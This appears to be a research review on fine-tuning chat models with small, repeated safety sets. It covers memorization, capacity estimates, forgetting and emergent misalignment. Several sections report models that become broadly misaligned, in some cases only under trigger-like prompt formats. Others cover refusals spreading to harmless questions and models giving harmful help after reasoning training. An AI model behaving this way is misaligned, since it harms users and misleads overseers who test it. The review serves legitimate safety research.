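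Their KL penalty also held back the intended behaviour, because they applied it to the training examples, whereas Soligo and Turner's team applied theirs to other domains. On an artificial algebra task in which the operators had swapped meanings, the penalized model scored 0 to 1%, compared with 30 to 38% after plain SFT.

The success of 5% benign data is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments, where good advice failed despite making up five-sixths of the mixture. The studies used different benign data and training setups, so the number of contrast examples alone is probably a poor predictor of whether they will work.

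### When models learn a condition anyway

Contrast examples can also teach the wrong condition. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat. On standard questions, less than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, but this rose to 25% when a system prompt told it to put its answers in a Python string. Even with the chat examples, the model had learned to behave badly in a broad way whenever the context looked like code, rather than only to write insecure code.

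In another of their experiments, fish recipes contained poison and all other recipes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

A developer who mixes refusals with ordinary chat could have a similar problem. If the refusals all come from one collection with a recognizable style, the model may answer everyday questions normally but refuse harmless ones written in that style, which a standard test of over-refusal could miss.

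*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) reports a result that is harder to explain on this view. Saxena trained three models only on harmful medical advice, and every prompt ended with an instruction to put the response between a start tag and an end tag. Because every example had this instruction, a rule that depended on it would fit the data no better than "always behave badly", so the models should have learned that simpler rule. Yet they gave misaligned answers to only 0 to 1% of general questions without the instruction, and to 12 to 23% with it.

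The misalignment also appeared with a similar phrase. One model that had learned to begin its answers with "it looks like a duck" was misaligned 17.5% of the time when a prompt asked for that phrase, and 23.8% of the time when the prompt asked for "it quacks like a duck".

One possible explanation is that gradient descent attaches a new behaviour to whatever features are active during training, and an unusual formatting instruction is an easy one to attach it to. But all of Soligo and Turner's examples also had medical content, and the behaviour still spread. The two results may differ only in degree. Saxena's models trained on financial advice gave misaligned answers to 6 to 16% of general questions even without the instruction, compared with 21 to 40% with it. In any case, we cannot predict which features a model will use by counting the bits in a rule.

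A distinctive prompt format in a refusal set might keep the model from refusing balloon questions, but it could also keep the model from refusing a 301st harmful request that a user phrases normally.

### Response length and prompt format

Training examples can share superficial features that have nothing to do with harm, and these may be easier to learn than any rule about values. Response length was such a feature in *An Emergent Mirage*, where the safe examples that seemed to realign misaligned models were much longer than the risky ones. Misalignment fell sharply after only 40 safe examples, and further training on risky financial advice did not bring it back. After the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again.

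This objection applies more to the apparent cure than to the original spread, which they reproduced. But it weakens one argument for a simple switch, and it suggests that a set of short refusals would also fit another simple rule, "answer briefly". If the helpful contrast examples are all long, length and harmfulness will still vary together, so a developer should include some short ones.

Prompt format more directly affects how far misalignment originally spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Changing the format cut the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%, and advice-style data caused more misalignment than code-style data. The usual test questions resemble requests for advice, so part of what looks like a general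 rule may be behavior that carries over because the prompts are similar.

They also measured how close each test prompt was to the training prompts in the original model's internal representations. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. A model following the rule "always be bad" should show no such decline. Part of the correlation may have another cause, though, because in three of the four datasets, prompts close to the training data were also more open-ended, and open-ended prompts leave more room for a harmful answer.

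Li and colleagues found further evidence against the idea of one general rule. Soligo and Turner's team had reported that different harmful datasets led to the same internal direction for misalignment. In one model, Li and colleagues found similar directions for medical and financial advice, but almost unrelated ones for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.3%.

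In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built datasets that combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing), and trained a model on harmful responses from one combination at a time. Misalignment spread more readily to other subjects than to other tasks, so a model trained on bad medical advice might give bad financial advice but still summarize a medical text fairly well. The model seems to have tied the bad behavior more to giving advice than to discussing medicine.

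If refusals spread the same way, the model is more likely to refuse the balloon question than the maths problem, because the balloon question asks for instructions, as do many harmful requests in a refusal set. This is a guess from bad-advice data, but the developer can test it by checking whether the model refuses harmless how-to questions first, even those on subjects far from anything in the training set.

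Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that researchers have tested these explanations on different data, models and training setups, so their results can't settle which is right. They trained eight models on each of thirteen datasets using the same procedure, and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Even fine-tuned models with identical scores on the standard questions often differed widely in how much they deceived users or discriminated, which is some evidence against the idea that they had all learned the same simple rule.

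One of the eight models, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed on any dataset. Its rate of misaligned answers went from 13.5% to 13.7%. The researchers suspect that its unusual architecture explains this, because their adapters modified the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers and didn't modify the mechanism that replaces attention in the other 48. If so, the rule that training settles on depends on which weights a developer trains as well as on the examples, and the same 300 refusals could teach one rule through an adapter and another through full fine-tuning.

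## The view that repetition is harmless or useful

Pretraining data already includes a great deal of worked mathematics and probably many polite refusals. On this view, fine-tuning mostly elicits abilities the model already has, and repeating a few good examples does this better than training on many examples once. Memorization would then be a sign that training has worked, and a developer would lose little by training a model on the same 300 refusals thirty times.

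### A few examples many times, or many examples once

Kopiczko and colleagues compared training runs with the same budget of 51,200 updates, using one example per update. At one extreme, a model saw 51,200 different examples once. At the other, it saw 200 examples 256 times. They used three base models, meaning pretrained models without any fine-tuning, and tested them on two years of AIME, an American maths competition, and on graduate-level science questions from a benchmark called GPQA. The average accuracies were:

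| Passes | Unique examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

The researchers had chosen each model's learning rate to suit a single pass over 51,200 examples, so the repeated sets won despite a handicap.

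Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found the same advantage in a 14-billion-parameter base model. After eight passes over about 2,500 maths solutions, the model scored 61.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 48.0% after one pass over about 20,000. Both runs used 640 updates. The model trained on the repeated set was also better at programming, science and instruction-following, although the examples covered only maths. Scores on many tests fell early in training and later recovered, so a developer who stops after one pass may be testing the model when its scores are near their lowest.

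Additional examples still helped in both studies if the model saw each one often enough. In one of Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, sixteen passes over 400 maths solutions gave an average accuracy of 26.1%, and sixteen passes over 1,600 gave 35.5%, though the second run had four times as many updates. Ren and colleagues kept the number of updates at 640 and used larger batches to fit in eight passes over all 20,000 examples, which gave the best AIME result, 66.0%.

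### What the extra passes taught

Much of the improvement came from the model finishing more of its answers. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit after one pass, and about 89% after 32 passes. Unfinished answers count as wrong because they have no final result to mark.

Kopiczko and colleagues counted finished and correct answers separately among 792 answers to GPQA questions. The model trained for one pass finished 244 and got 105 right, or 43% of those it finished. The model trained for sixteen passes finished 781 and got 317 right, or 41%. Total correct answers tripled, but accuracy among finished answers did not improve. This comparison may understate how much the reasoning improved, because the questions the first model finished were probably easier.

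After sixteen passes over 400 solutions with incorrect final answers, Olmo3-7B scored 40.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 37.3% after training on correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems and so contained useful attempts. Whatever the reason, the model improved without correct answers, which also fits the idea that training elicited reasoning it could already do.

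This makes the result less reassuring for refusals. The habit of finishing an answer can spread harmlessly because it is useful on every question, but refusing is useful on only a few. If repetition is good at bringing out a general habit, thirty passes over 300 refusals might make the model refuse the balloon question too, though Kopiczko and colleagues did not test this.

### Where the case is weaker

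The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, peaked at eight passes and had lost more than half of its accuracy by 128, though it still did better than after a single pass. The decline could come from the repetition or from having only 400 unique examples, since more passes mean fewer unique examples under the fixed budget. Under the capacity view, a small model should decline most, but this model also had the highest learning rate of the three, so the result fits the large-update view as well.

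Kopiczko and colleagues checked for forgetting with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Olmo3-7B lost some accuracy under both kinds of training, but it lost less from repeating 200 examples than from the same number of updates on fresh ones. This is good evidence that repetition doesn't always erase more knowledge. But the researchers scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, so the model didn't have to write anything. Joshi and colleagues' models lost far more on free-form writing than on tests with fixed options. MMLU also doesn't test whether a model answers harmless questions or how it reasons about a broken promise. Olmo3-7B was a base model, so the experiment couldn't show whether repetition damages an assistant's character.

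Ren and colleagues found that their models gave harmful help more often after eight passes over maths solutions with long reasoning, a change that maths and knowledge tests would have missed. The share of one model's responses to harmful requests that contained excuses such as "for educational purposes" rose from 6.3% before training to 67.3% after. Safety declined much less when the researchers removed the reasoning from the same solutions, so they blame the style of reasoning rather than the maths.

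There is also evidence from tasks that don't centre on long reasoning. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks, for one to eight passes. Scores on the trained task held steady or rose through eight passes, as supporters of repetition would expect, but general instruction-following fell in about half of the setups. In the steepest reported drop, a Qwen3-8B model's instruction-following score fell from 78% before fine-tuning to 73% after two passes over customer-support examples and 34% after eight.

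Those runs did not hold the number of updates fixed, so eight passes also meant four times as many updates as two. In a single test of the learning rate, O'Neill and colleagues trained a model for eight passes and got an instruction-following score of 39% when the rate declined during training and 15% when it stayed constant. At least part of the damage therefore seems to come from long training at a high learning rate.

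### The same accuracy, less variety

A model can keep its accuracy while becoming worse in other ways, which Ruan and colleagues call over-memorization. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 maths examples and compared it after three and ten passes:

| | 3 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard school maths test | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Same test with a harmless opening sentence added | 74.1% | 72.4% |
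| Average of six less familiar tests | 60.2% | 58.1% |

The added sentences included "First, let's tackle this step by step together." The losses were small, and one of the six less familiar tests improved. But perplexity on the standard test was about four and a half times as high after ten passes, and the model's answers had become less varied. When the researchers let each model try a problem three or more times, the model trained for three passes solved more problems. Making the other model's sampling more random did not eliminate the difference.

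Perplexity can rise while accuracy holds steady because most problems have many correct solutions. If a problem has ten and a model gives each a probability of 5%, its accuracy is 50% and its loss on the reference solution is log 20, or about 3.0. If training then raises the probability of one of the other nine to 90% and lowers that of the reference solution to 0.1%, accuracy rises to at least 90%, but loss on the reference solution rises to 6.9. Kopiczko and colleagues also found that loss on unseen examples rose substantially while accuracy improved.

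Variety can fall as accuracy rises for a similar reason. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, while another always solves the same 60 and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the second model scores higher, 60% against about 50%. With ten attempts per problem, the first model solves nearly all of them, while the second still solves only 60.

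*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) measures how many programming problems a model solves in at least one of 100 attempts. By this measure, three passes over the training data were already too many, though on one benchmark two passes beat three by only 1.2 points. The pass with the lowest loss on held-out examples was also among the best. A developer who wants varied answers may therefore have good reason to watch this loss, although Kopiczko and colleagues found it unhelpful for predicting accuracy.

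Training for more passes sometimes gave better results even when the model had several attempts at each problem. In Kopiczko and colleagues' main experiment, the share of problems that Olmo3-7B solved at least once rose from 40.1% after one pass to 73.7% after 32. The model trained for one pass seldom finished an answer, so few of its attempts were usable. Repetition probably helps a model solve more of the problems while it is still learning to finish its answers, and makes its answers less varied after that.

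Ruan and colleagues also found ways to keep the benefits of long training. They averaged the weight changes after three and ten passes, and the combined model scored 78.5% on the standard test and 61.4% on the less familiar ones, better than either original. In another experiment, they multiplied each token's loss by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token, so that wording the model knows has less influence on training. Accuracy on the less familiar tests was then 60.9% after ten passes, so ten passes alone don't make the damage inevitable.

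### Equal until the next round of training

Even a thorough test straight after fine-tuning can miss harm that appears only when someone trains the model again. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) used an adapter to train a 9-billion-parameter base model on its own correct solutions to maths problems. Every version received 140 updates of 32 solutions each. One version was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. A third was trained on the same 579 problems as the first, just as often, but almost always with a new solution.

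Sheikh then continued training the same adapters on material unrelated to maths. The realistic case was one pass over 8,544 everyday instructions. Two stress tests made 20 updates at three times the learning rate, one on the same kind of instructions and the other on puzzles with bare answers. Accuracy on 221 competition problems was:

| Earlier training | Before further training | After one pass of instructions | After instruction stress test | After bare-answer stress test |
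|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same solutions, about 8 passes | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| More solutions, one pass | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Same problems, new solutions | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

Sheikh started every response inside the model's reasoning section, so these losses weren't simply due to the model skipping its reasoning. The version with new solutions kept its accuracy, so the repeated text caused the losses, not the small number of problems.

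After about three passes over the repeated solutions, the model lost no more than about 3 points in either stress test, but after five it lost 9.5 points in the instruction stress test. The same weakness appeared in two further runs, one with a larger model and one with a model from another family, but its size was unpredictable. In the instruction stress test, different repeated sets led to extra losses of between 12.6 and 61.1 points.

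Part of the explanation may lie in how adapters work. When an update changes an adapter's two matrices, their product *BA* changes by roughly

$$\Delta(BA) \approx B\,\Delta A + \Delta B\,A$$

The optimizer takes steps of similar size however large the matrices are, so the same step in *A* moves the model further when *B* is larger. Repetition made *B* about twice as large as a single pass over more solutions did, and later updates moved the model's weights about 1.6 times as far. Sheikh suspects that *B* grows because gradients from the same text add up over many passes.

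If this were the whole explanation, merging the adapter into the model and starting a new one should remove the problem. It did for the pass over everyday instructions, after which accuracy was 96.2%. But in the instruction stress test the merged model still fell to 86.4%, compared with 95.1% for the model that had seen more solutions once. Some of the fragility must therefore lie in the merged weights, though this evidence comes from a single run.

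Five updates of reasoning training closed 98% of the gap that the instruction stress test had opened. Twenty updates on examples that showed the format of reasoning, with almost no maths in them, worked just as well. This is hard to explain as crowding out, since the mathematical knowledge was evidently still stored. In a gentler round of instruction training, the model trained on repeated solutions lost 13.1 points more than the one trained on a larger set of solutions seen once each. Replaying the original solutions in one-sixteenth of each batch cut that difference to 1.1 points.

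These results all concern a skill the model already had. Sheikh also taught it one it lacked, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 within a limited number of tokens. Before this training, the model solved 0.2% of these problems. It solved 37.9% after repeated training on 579 worked solutions and 66.3% after one pass over 4,480. So repetition brought out an existing skill without immediate harm, but it was a worse way to teach a new one than a single pass over more examples.

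A chat model can already refuse requests, so the developer's case is closer to the first kind of training. The model might do well on every test after thirty passes and then change sharply when a customer continues training the same adapter on ordinary instructions. Sheikh's results concern the skill that the repeated examples trained, so the refusals themselves would be most likely to change. It is unclear whether maths or moral reasoning would also become fragile, but the developer could test this by giving the model a short round of further training before release.

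### When to stop

Because researchers disagree about what to measure, they give conflicting advice about when to stop training. Kopiczko and colleagues recommend adding passes until the model's top prediction matches nearly every token in the training responses. Even under this rule, a developer whose model memorized all 300 refusals in ten passes would have no reason to run another twenty. Ruan and colleagues advise running one to four passes and choosing the most accurate version whose perplexity on held-out examples is still acceptable.

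In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) looked for an early sign of full memorization because they wanted to keep models from reciting private training data. They gave a model the beginning of a training example and measured how many runs of four to six tokens in its continuation matched the original. When many of these runs matched, the model was more likely to soon recite the example word for word.

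Stopping training when the average score reached 20 out of 100 cut the share of recited examples from about 18% to 8%, averaged over six models. It also lowered task performance by about 8 points, which suggests that the later passes were still useful. Reciting a refusal reveals nothing private, so a developer training on refusals has less reason to accept that loss, but the score could still give an early warning that takes little compute.

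Another approach is to space the repeats further apart. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, propose showing a text again only once the model has begun to forget it. They measured forgetting in a 100-million-parameter model during pretraining:

$$\Delta(\tau) = \text{loss on unseen text} - \text{loss on text seen } \tau \text{ tokens ago}$$

A large gap means the model still remembers the text. Most of the gap disappeared after another 1 to 5 billion tokens. The researchers then repeated 800 million tokens of maths, with varying amounts of web text in each cycle. Maths accuracy peaked after about 30 passes with 50 million tokens of web text, about 125 with 150 million, and about 175 with 800 million.

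Adding just 50 million tokens of web text made the model much better at maths than repeating the maths data alone did, even though it barely lengthened the interval between repeats. Spacing may therefore not be the main reason for the improvement, and Zuo and colleagues think the added variety helped.

The chat model sees the 300 refusals again after only about 30,000 tokens, and the shortest of those forgetting times is more than 30,000 times as long. A small model in pretraining is a poor guide to a chat model in fine-tuning, but the chat model seems unlikely to forget much between passes. Mixing the refusals into a much larger set of ordinary conversations would give it more time to forget, as well as practice at answering harmless questions.

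## Does a small safety set come near a model's capacity?

On the capacity view, memorizing 300 refusals does harm only if it uses capacity the model needs for earlier knowledge. A developer can estimate how likely that is by dividing the number of bits needed to store the refusals by the number the model can hold.

### Measuring capacity with random strings

A model's weights hold general knowledge and memories of particular examples, and both help it predict text. A model that gives all 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ may have memorized them from a training example or worked them out.

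Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two with a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the data. For ordinary text, they used a model trained on a much larger collection, which presumably knows the language well but remembers little about any one passage. They estimate how much a trained model has memorized about an example *x* as

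$$\text{mem}(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\left(p_{\text{trained}}(x),\ p_{\text{ref}}(x)\right)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

This is how many fewer bits the trained model needs to encode *x* than a reference model that captures only general knowledge. If the reference model needs 80 bits for a refusal and the fine-tuned model needs 5, the fine-tuned model has memorized 75 bits of it. If the fine-tuned model needs at least as many bits as the reference model, it has memorized nothing.

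Morris and colleagues measured the most a model can store by training models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704. Because no string helps to predict another, a model can encode a string in fewer than 704 bits only if it has stored information about that string.

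They trained small transformers from scratch on increasingly large sets of these strings, for a million updates each. The number of bits stored rose with the size of the set and then levelled off. A model with 6.9 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 complete strings. The models stored an average of 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.8 with 32-bit weights, and the researchers' overall estimate is about 3.6. Doubling the precision of the weights added little, so most of the extra bits in each weight evidently stored no training data.

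### The refusals in a large model

At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can hold 28.8 billion bits. Suppose a developer has 1,000 refusals of 60 tokens each, and that each token takes 2 bits to encode before training. The refusals then fill

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 60 \times 2}{8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6} = \frac{120{,}000}{28.8 \times 10^9} \approx 0.0004\%$$

of the model. The 300 refusals in the opening case, at 100 tokens each, would need half as many bits. Thirty passes don't raise the figure, because the model has to store each refusal only once.

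Two bits per token is probably too high. A language model's loss on its training data is usually only about 1 bit per token, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Refusals may well need less, because they reuse stock phrases.

Much larger safety sets would also fit. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues trained Claude models on 30 million tokens of transcripts, which at 2 bits per token would take up about 0.2% of an 8-billion-parameter model's capacity.

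### The repeated text in pretraining

The repeated data would fill a much larger share of capacity in the experiment where Hernandez and colleagues made an 800-million-parameter model perform like one about half its size. That model could hold about 2.9 billion bits. The repeated set had 100 million tokens, which at roughly 4 bits per token would need 400 million bits, or 14% of capacity. A typical loss for a model of that size is 2.0 nats per token, or 2.9 bits, which would lower the share to 10%. Even that is about 24,000 times the share that the refusals would fill in the larger model.

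A share of 10% to 14% supports the suspicion that memorization used a lot of the model's capacity, but it doesn't fully explain the damage. We would expect a model that loses 14% of its capacity to perform like one about 14% smaller, not one half the size.

Part of the gap may arise because models store text inefficiently when they have seen it only a moderate number of times. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, point out that Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact but only 1 bit after 100. Hernandez and colleagues' repeated text also appeared 100 times. At 1 bit per parameter, it would fill 36% to 50% of the model's capacity, which is much closer to the observed damage.

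Even if models could store only 1 bit per parameter, the most damaging repeated set would fill only about 6% of Chudnovsky and colleagues' largest model. That is too little to explain why a third of the computing was wasted, so assuming a lower capacity doesn't make the capacity view fit every case.

### The refusals in an adapter

An adapter can be too small to hold all the refusals. A rank-1 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has two lists of 4,096 weights, or 8,192 in all. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold about 29,000 bits, enough for only 245 of the 1,000 refusals.

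Even this estimate is optimistic, because an adapter weight stores less than an ordinary one. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters on random strings while keeping the original models frozen. Rank-1 adapters on two pretrained Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trainable weight, although the amount stored was still rising when training stopped. At that rate, the adapter in the example would hold 16,000 to 20,000 bits.

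How much an adapter stores also depends on where it is in the network. In the smaller Qwen model, adapters on the MLP layers, which process each token separately, stored 2.27 bits per weight, while adapters of about the same size on the attention layers stored 0.53.

At 2 bits per weight, the 120,000 bits of refusals compare with four adapters as follows:

| Adapter | Trainable weights | Bits it can hold | Share the refusals need |
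|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 8,192 | 16,000 | 730% |
| Rank 16, same matrix | 131,000 | 262,000 | 46% |
| Rank 1, every matrix in Llama-3.1-8B | 3 million | 6 million | 2% |
| Rank 16, every linear layer of a 7-billion-parameter model | 40 million | 80 million | 0.15% |

The last two are closer to what developers normally use, and both have plenty of room.

An adapter that has reached its capacity also can't overwrite the original model, because the original weights stay fixed. The refusals would compete for the adapter's capacity with one another and with anything else it is meant to learn, such as contrast examples or an earlier round of fine-tuning. The model could still get worse at maths, because the adapter changes its outputs, but the frozen weights would still contain its mathematical knowledge.

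### What if the model is already full?

A developer can't assume that a chat model has spare capacity. Morris and colleagues mention a recent 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 1 bit per token, that text contains about 500 times as much information as the model can hold. The model was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. That falls between the two small models that Marek and colleagues compared, one trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which had spare capacity, and one trained on 17,000, which was near capacity. Nobody has measured how much of its capacity such a chat model uses.

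If the model were completely full and every new bit displaced an old one, memorizing the 1,000 refusals would displace 120,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes, and leave more than 99.999% of what it had stored. Even in a 6-million-parameter model like the ones Marek and colleagues trained, the refusals would displace only about 0.6% of the total. So a saturated model can lose stored information this way, but a set this small should displace very little.

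Researchers have often measured much larger damage. Huang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model lost about half its accuracy on maths and science tests after five passes over 1,000 refusals. If those refusals took 120 bits each, they would fill about 0.0001% of the model's capacity, so lack of room almost certainly didn't cause the loss. Lack of room alone also can't explain why Joshi and colleagues still saw catastrophic forgetting in a 14-billion-parameter model.

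If storing one new bit destroyed a thousand old ones, the model would be losing knowledge it had room to keep. A defender of the capacity view who argued that the exchange need not be one for one would therefore be describing the large-update view.

A small change in the weights can also affect a model's behaviour on all kinds of prompts. Soligo and Turner's team made models broadly misaligned using rank-1 adapters that were probably far too small to store the wording of the 6,000 training answers. Switching to a different general rule may take very few bits, so a refusal set could do a lot of harm while using almost none of the model's capacity.

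Spare capacity may make a model less likely to learn when to refuse. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the loss on unseen text began to improve only once the dataset held more bits than the model could store. One explanation they discuss is that a model that can't store every example has to find patterns the examples share. A thousand refusals don't force a large model to do this, because it can memorize each one. This worry applies less to a chat model than to one trained from scratch, because a chat model has already learned a good deal about refusing.

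### How far to trust the estimate

The models in the random-string experiments had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, so applying the result to an 8-billion-parameter model means extrapolating by a factor of at least 400. Morris and colleagues also trained models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, but used them to test a formula that predicts, partly from capacity, how reliably someone could tell from a model's loss whether a passage was in its training data. The predicted scores were within 3 points of the observed ones when the task was nearly impossible or nearly trivial, and 4 to 9 points too high in between. This is only indirect evidence that the capacity estimate holds for larger models.

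The estimate also depends on the task. Song and Ye used the same method on small transformers that had to memorize only one random answer per question, and measured 0.785 bits per parameter.

Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier estimates of capacity are too low because researchers trained too briefly and tuned their settings too little. They showed small transformers each of a set of random facts up to 40,000 times, and searched for the narrowest network that could memorize them all. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so each added unit of width multiplied the number of facts the network could hold. However, this result leaves out the embedding table, which holds trainable numbers for every entity and grew with the number of facts. Some of the information may have been stored there.

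None of this changes the answer for full fine-tuning of a large model. The true capacity would have to be 0.0015 bits per parameter, about 2,400 times lower than the estimate, for 1,000 refusals to fill even 1% of an 8-billion-parameter model. The adapter calculation is much more sensitive to the capacity estimate. At 1 bit per token, 300 refusals of 60 tokens each need 18,000 bits, which fit in the smallest adapter if each weight stores 2.5 bits but not if it stores 2.0.

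### Can a short run use the free space?

Morris and colleagues trained for a million updates of 2,048 strings each, while thirty passes over 300 refusals make at most 9,000 updates. A model might have much more unused capacity than such a short run can fill.

A small safety set uses little of a model's capacity, though. Tan and colleagues hid random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, in the fine-tuning data of a small chat model. The adapter stored 4.5 of those bits after three exposures, 18.9 after twelve and 23.8 after forty-eight. Thirty passes would therefore probably store most of the arbitrary details in a refusal.

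Ordinary examples can take up much less capacity than this. In another test, Tan and colleagues trained the same kind of adapter on 2,000 three-digit addition problems for three passes, and it stored only about 193 bits specific to those examples. The answers were short and the model could already solve most of the problems, but a chat model can also already produce most of a typical refusal.

It is harder to know which weights will store the refusals. The gradient points towards whatever change most quickly makes the refusals more likely, not towards unused weights, so training may change weights that the model also uses for maths or moral reasoning.

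### One crowded component

We also cannot tell from a model's total capacity whether a particular part of it is full. In one of Hernandez and colleagues' two-layer models, memorizing repeated text seems to have made a cruder attention head replace the induction head entirely, which fits the unusually heavy damage to copying.

Something similar could happen with refusals. Suppose a model relies on a component with 8,192 weights to distinguish harmful requests from ones that merely sound alarming. At 3.6 bits per weight, 245 memorized refusals would fill that component, even though they would take up only about a millionth of the whole model's capacity. The model might then refuse the balloon question while its maths ability stayed intact.

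This is speculation, since nobody has found such a component reaching capacity during refusal training. Tan and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it, because MLP layers stored arbitrary details much more easily than attention layers did. Memorized wordings may therefore be stored mostly in the MLP layers, away from mechanisms like induction heads. But a model could also use MLP layers to recognize harm.

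A developer could test whether memorized refusals crowd out other abilities by adding 64 random tokens to the end of each refusal. This would raise the information in a 60-token refusal from about 120 bits to about 824 without changing when the model should refuse. If other abilities declined no more than before, crowding out probably didn't cause the original damage. If they declined more, the result would be harder to interpret, because random tokens also produce large gradients, which could cause the extra damage themselves.

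## Do more passes spread a behaviour or confine it?

A model with plenty of spare capacity can memorize a few examples without learning a rule that connects them. Extra passes over those examples might therefore confine a behaviour to the domain the model was trained on. But they might also spread it if the model keeps changing after it has learned the task. Researchers have reported evidence for both. All of it comes from models trained to behave badly, so applying it to refusals is an inference.

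### A few examples, many passes

When Soligo and Turner's team trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, they needed a KL penalty to keep the behaviour from spreading. They could also confine it without the penalty by making many passes over very few unique examples, about 4 for a rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for a rank-32 adapter. With a rank-1 adapter, though, 5 examples were sometimes enough to make the model broadly misaligned.

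The narrow models had not learned the task well. They gave bad medical advice much less often, and in some cases all their misaligned answers were in Mandarin. Four training answers barely constrain a model's other responses, so odd side effects like this are not very surprising. A developer who tested only for misalignment could miss them.

With so few examples, the developer's choice of examples also matters. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing a fifth of the harmful examples from a training set lowered the misalignment rate by 5 points or raised it by 10, depending on which examples the researchers removed. The difference between four examples and five may therefore be partly due to the content of the fifth.

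### Had the adapter run out of room?

Perhaps a rank-1 adapter can memorize only about four answers, and training it on a fifth makes it learn a pattern they share. Morris and colleagues discuss a similar explanation for why models begin to generalize once their training data exceeds their capacity. A rough count shows whether four answers could fill such an adapter.

Suppose the adapter modifies the matrix that produces an MLP layer's output. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that *An Emergent Mirage* trained with a similar adapter, this matrix is 5,120 × 13,824, so a rank-1 adapter has 18,944 weights. At the 2 bits per weight that Tan and colleagues measured, the adapter can hold about 38,000 bits.

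The answers are short. In one that Li and colleagues print, the assistant wrongly tells a user that a new exercise routine and dietary supplements rule out giving blood for at least six months. That answer is about 30 tokens long. Allowing 60 tokens per answer, and a generous 3 bits per token because the advice goes against what the model would normally say, four answers need

$$\frac{4 \times 60 \times 3}{18{,}944 \times 2} = \frac{720}{37{,}888} \approx 2\%$$

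of the adapter's capacity. There would be room for about 210 answers.

A small adapter may recall less than this count suggests. In *How LoRA Remembers?*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to memorize a phone book of names and numbers. With ordinary SFT, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reproduced 2.3% of the entries exactly at rank 1 and all of them at rank 64. They also found that a few tokens can keep a low probability even when the average loss is close to zero, and that one wrong token can throw off the rest of the answer. Even so, four answers would fill the adapter only if its capacity were about one-fiftieth of the estimate.

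The rank-32 result is also hard to explain by capacity. That adapter has 32 times as many weights, and Tan and colleagues found that storage grows slightly faster than rank, which would give it about 50 times the capacity. If capacity set the limit, the model should have stayed narrow with well over a hundred examples, but the limit rose only about four- to sixfold. By the same rough estimate, the adapter could have held all 6,000 answers in the full set, yet the model trained on that set became broadly misaligned.

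The likelier explanation is therefore that memorizing a few answers is easier than learning a general rule. But assuming that the rule takes a fixed number of bits and each memorized answer takes another doesn't quite fit the results, because the set size above which the rule takes fewer bits would then be the same for both adapters. The larger adapter probably memorizes more easily. Song and Ye found that small networks memorized faster when the data filled less of their capacity, so a larger adapter might still be memorizing at a set size where a smaller one has begun to learn the rule.

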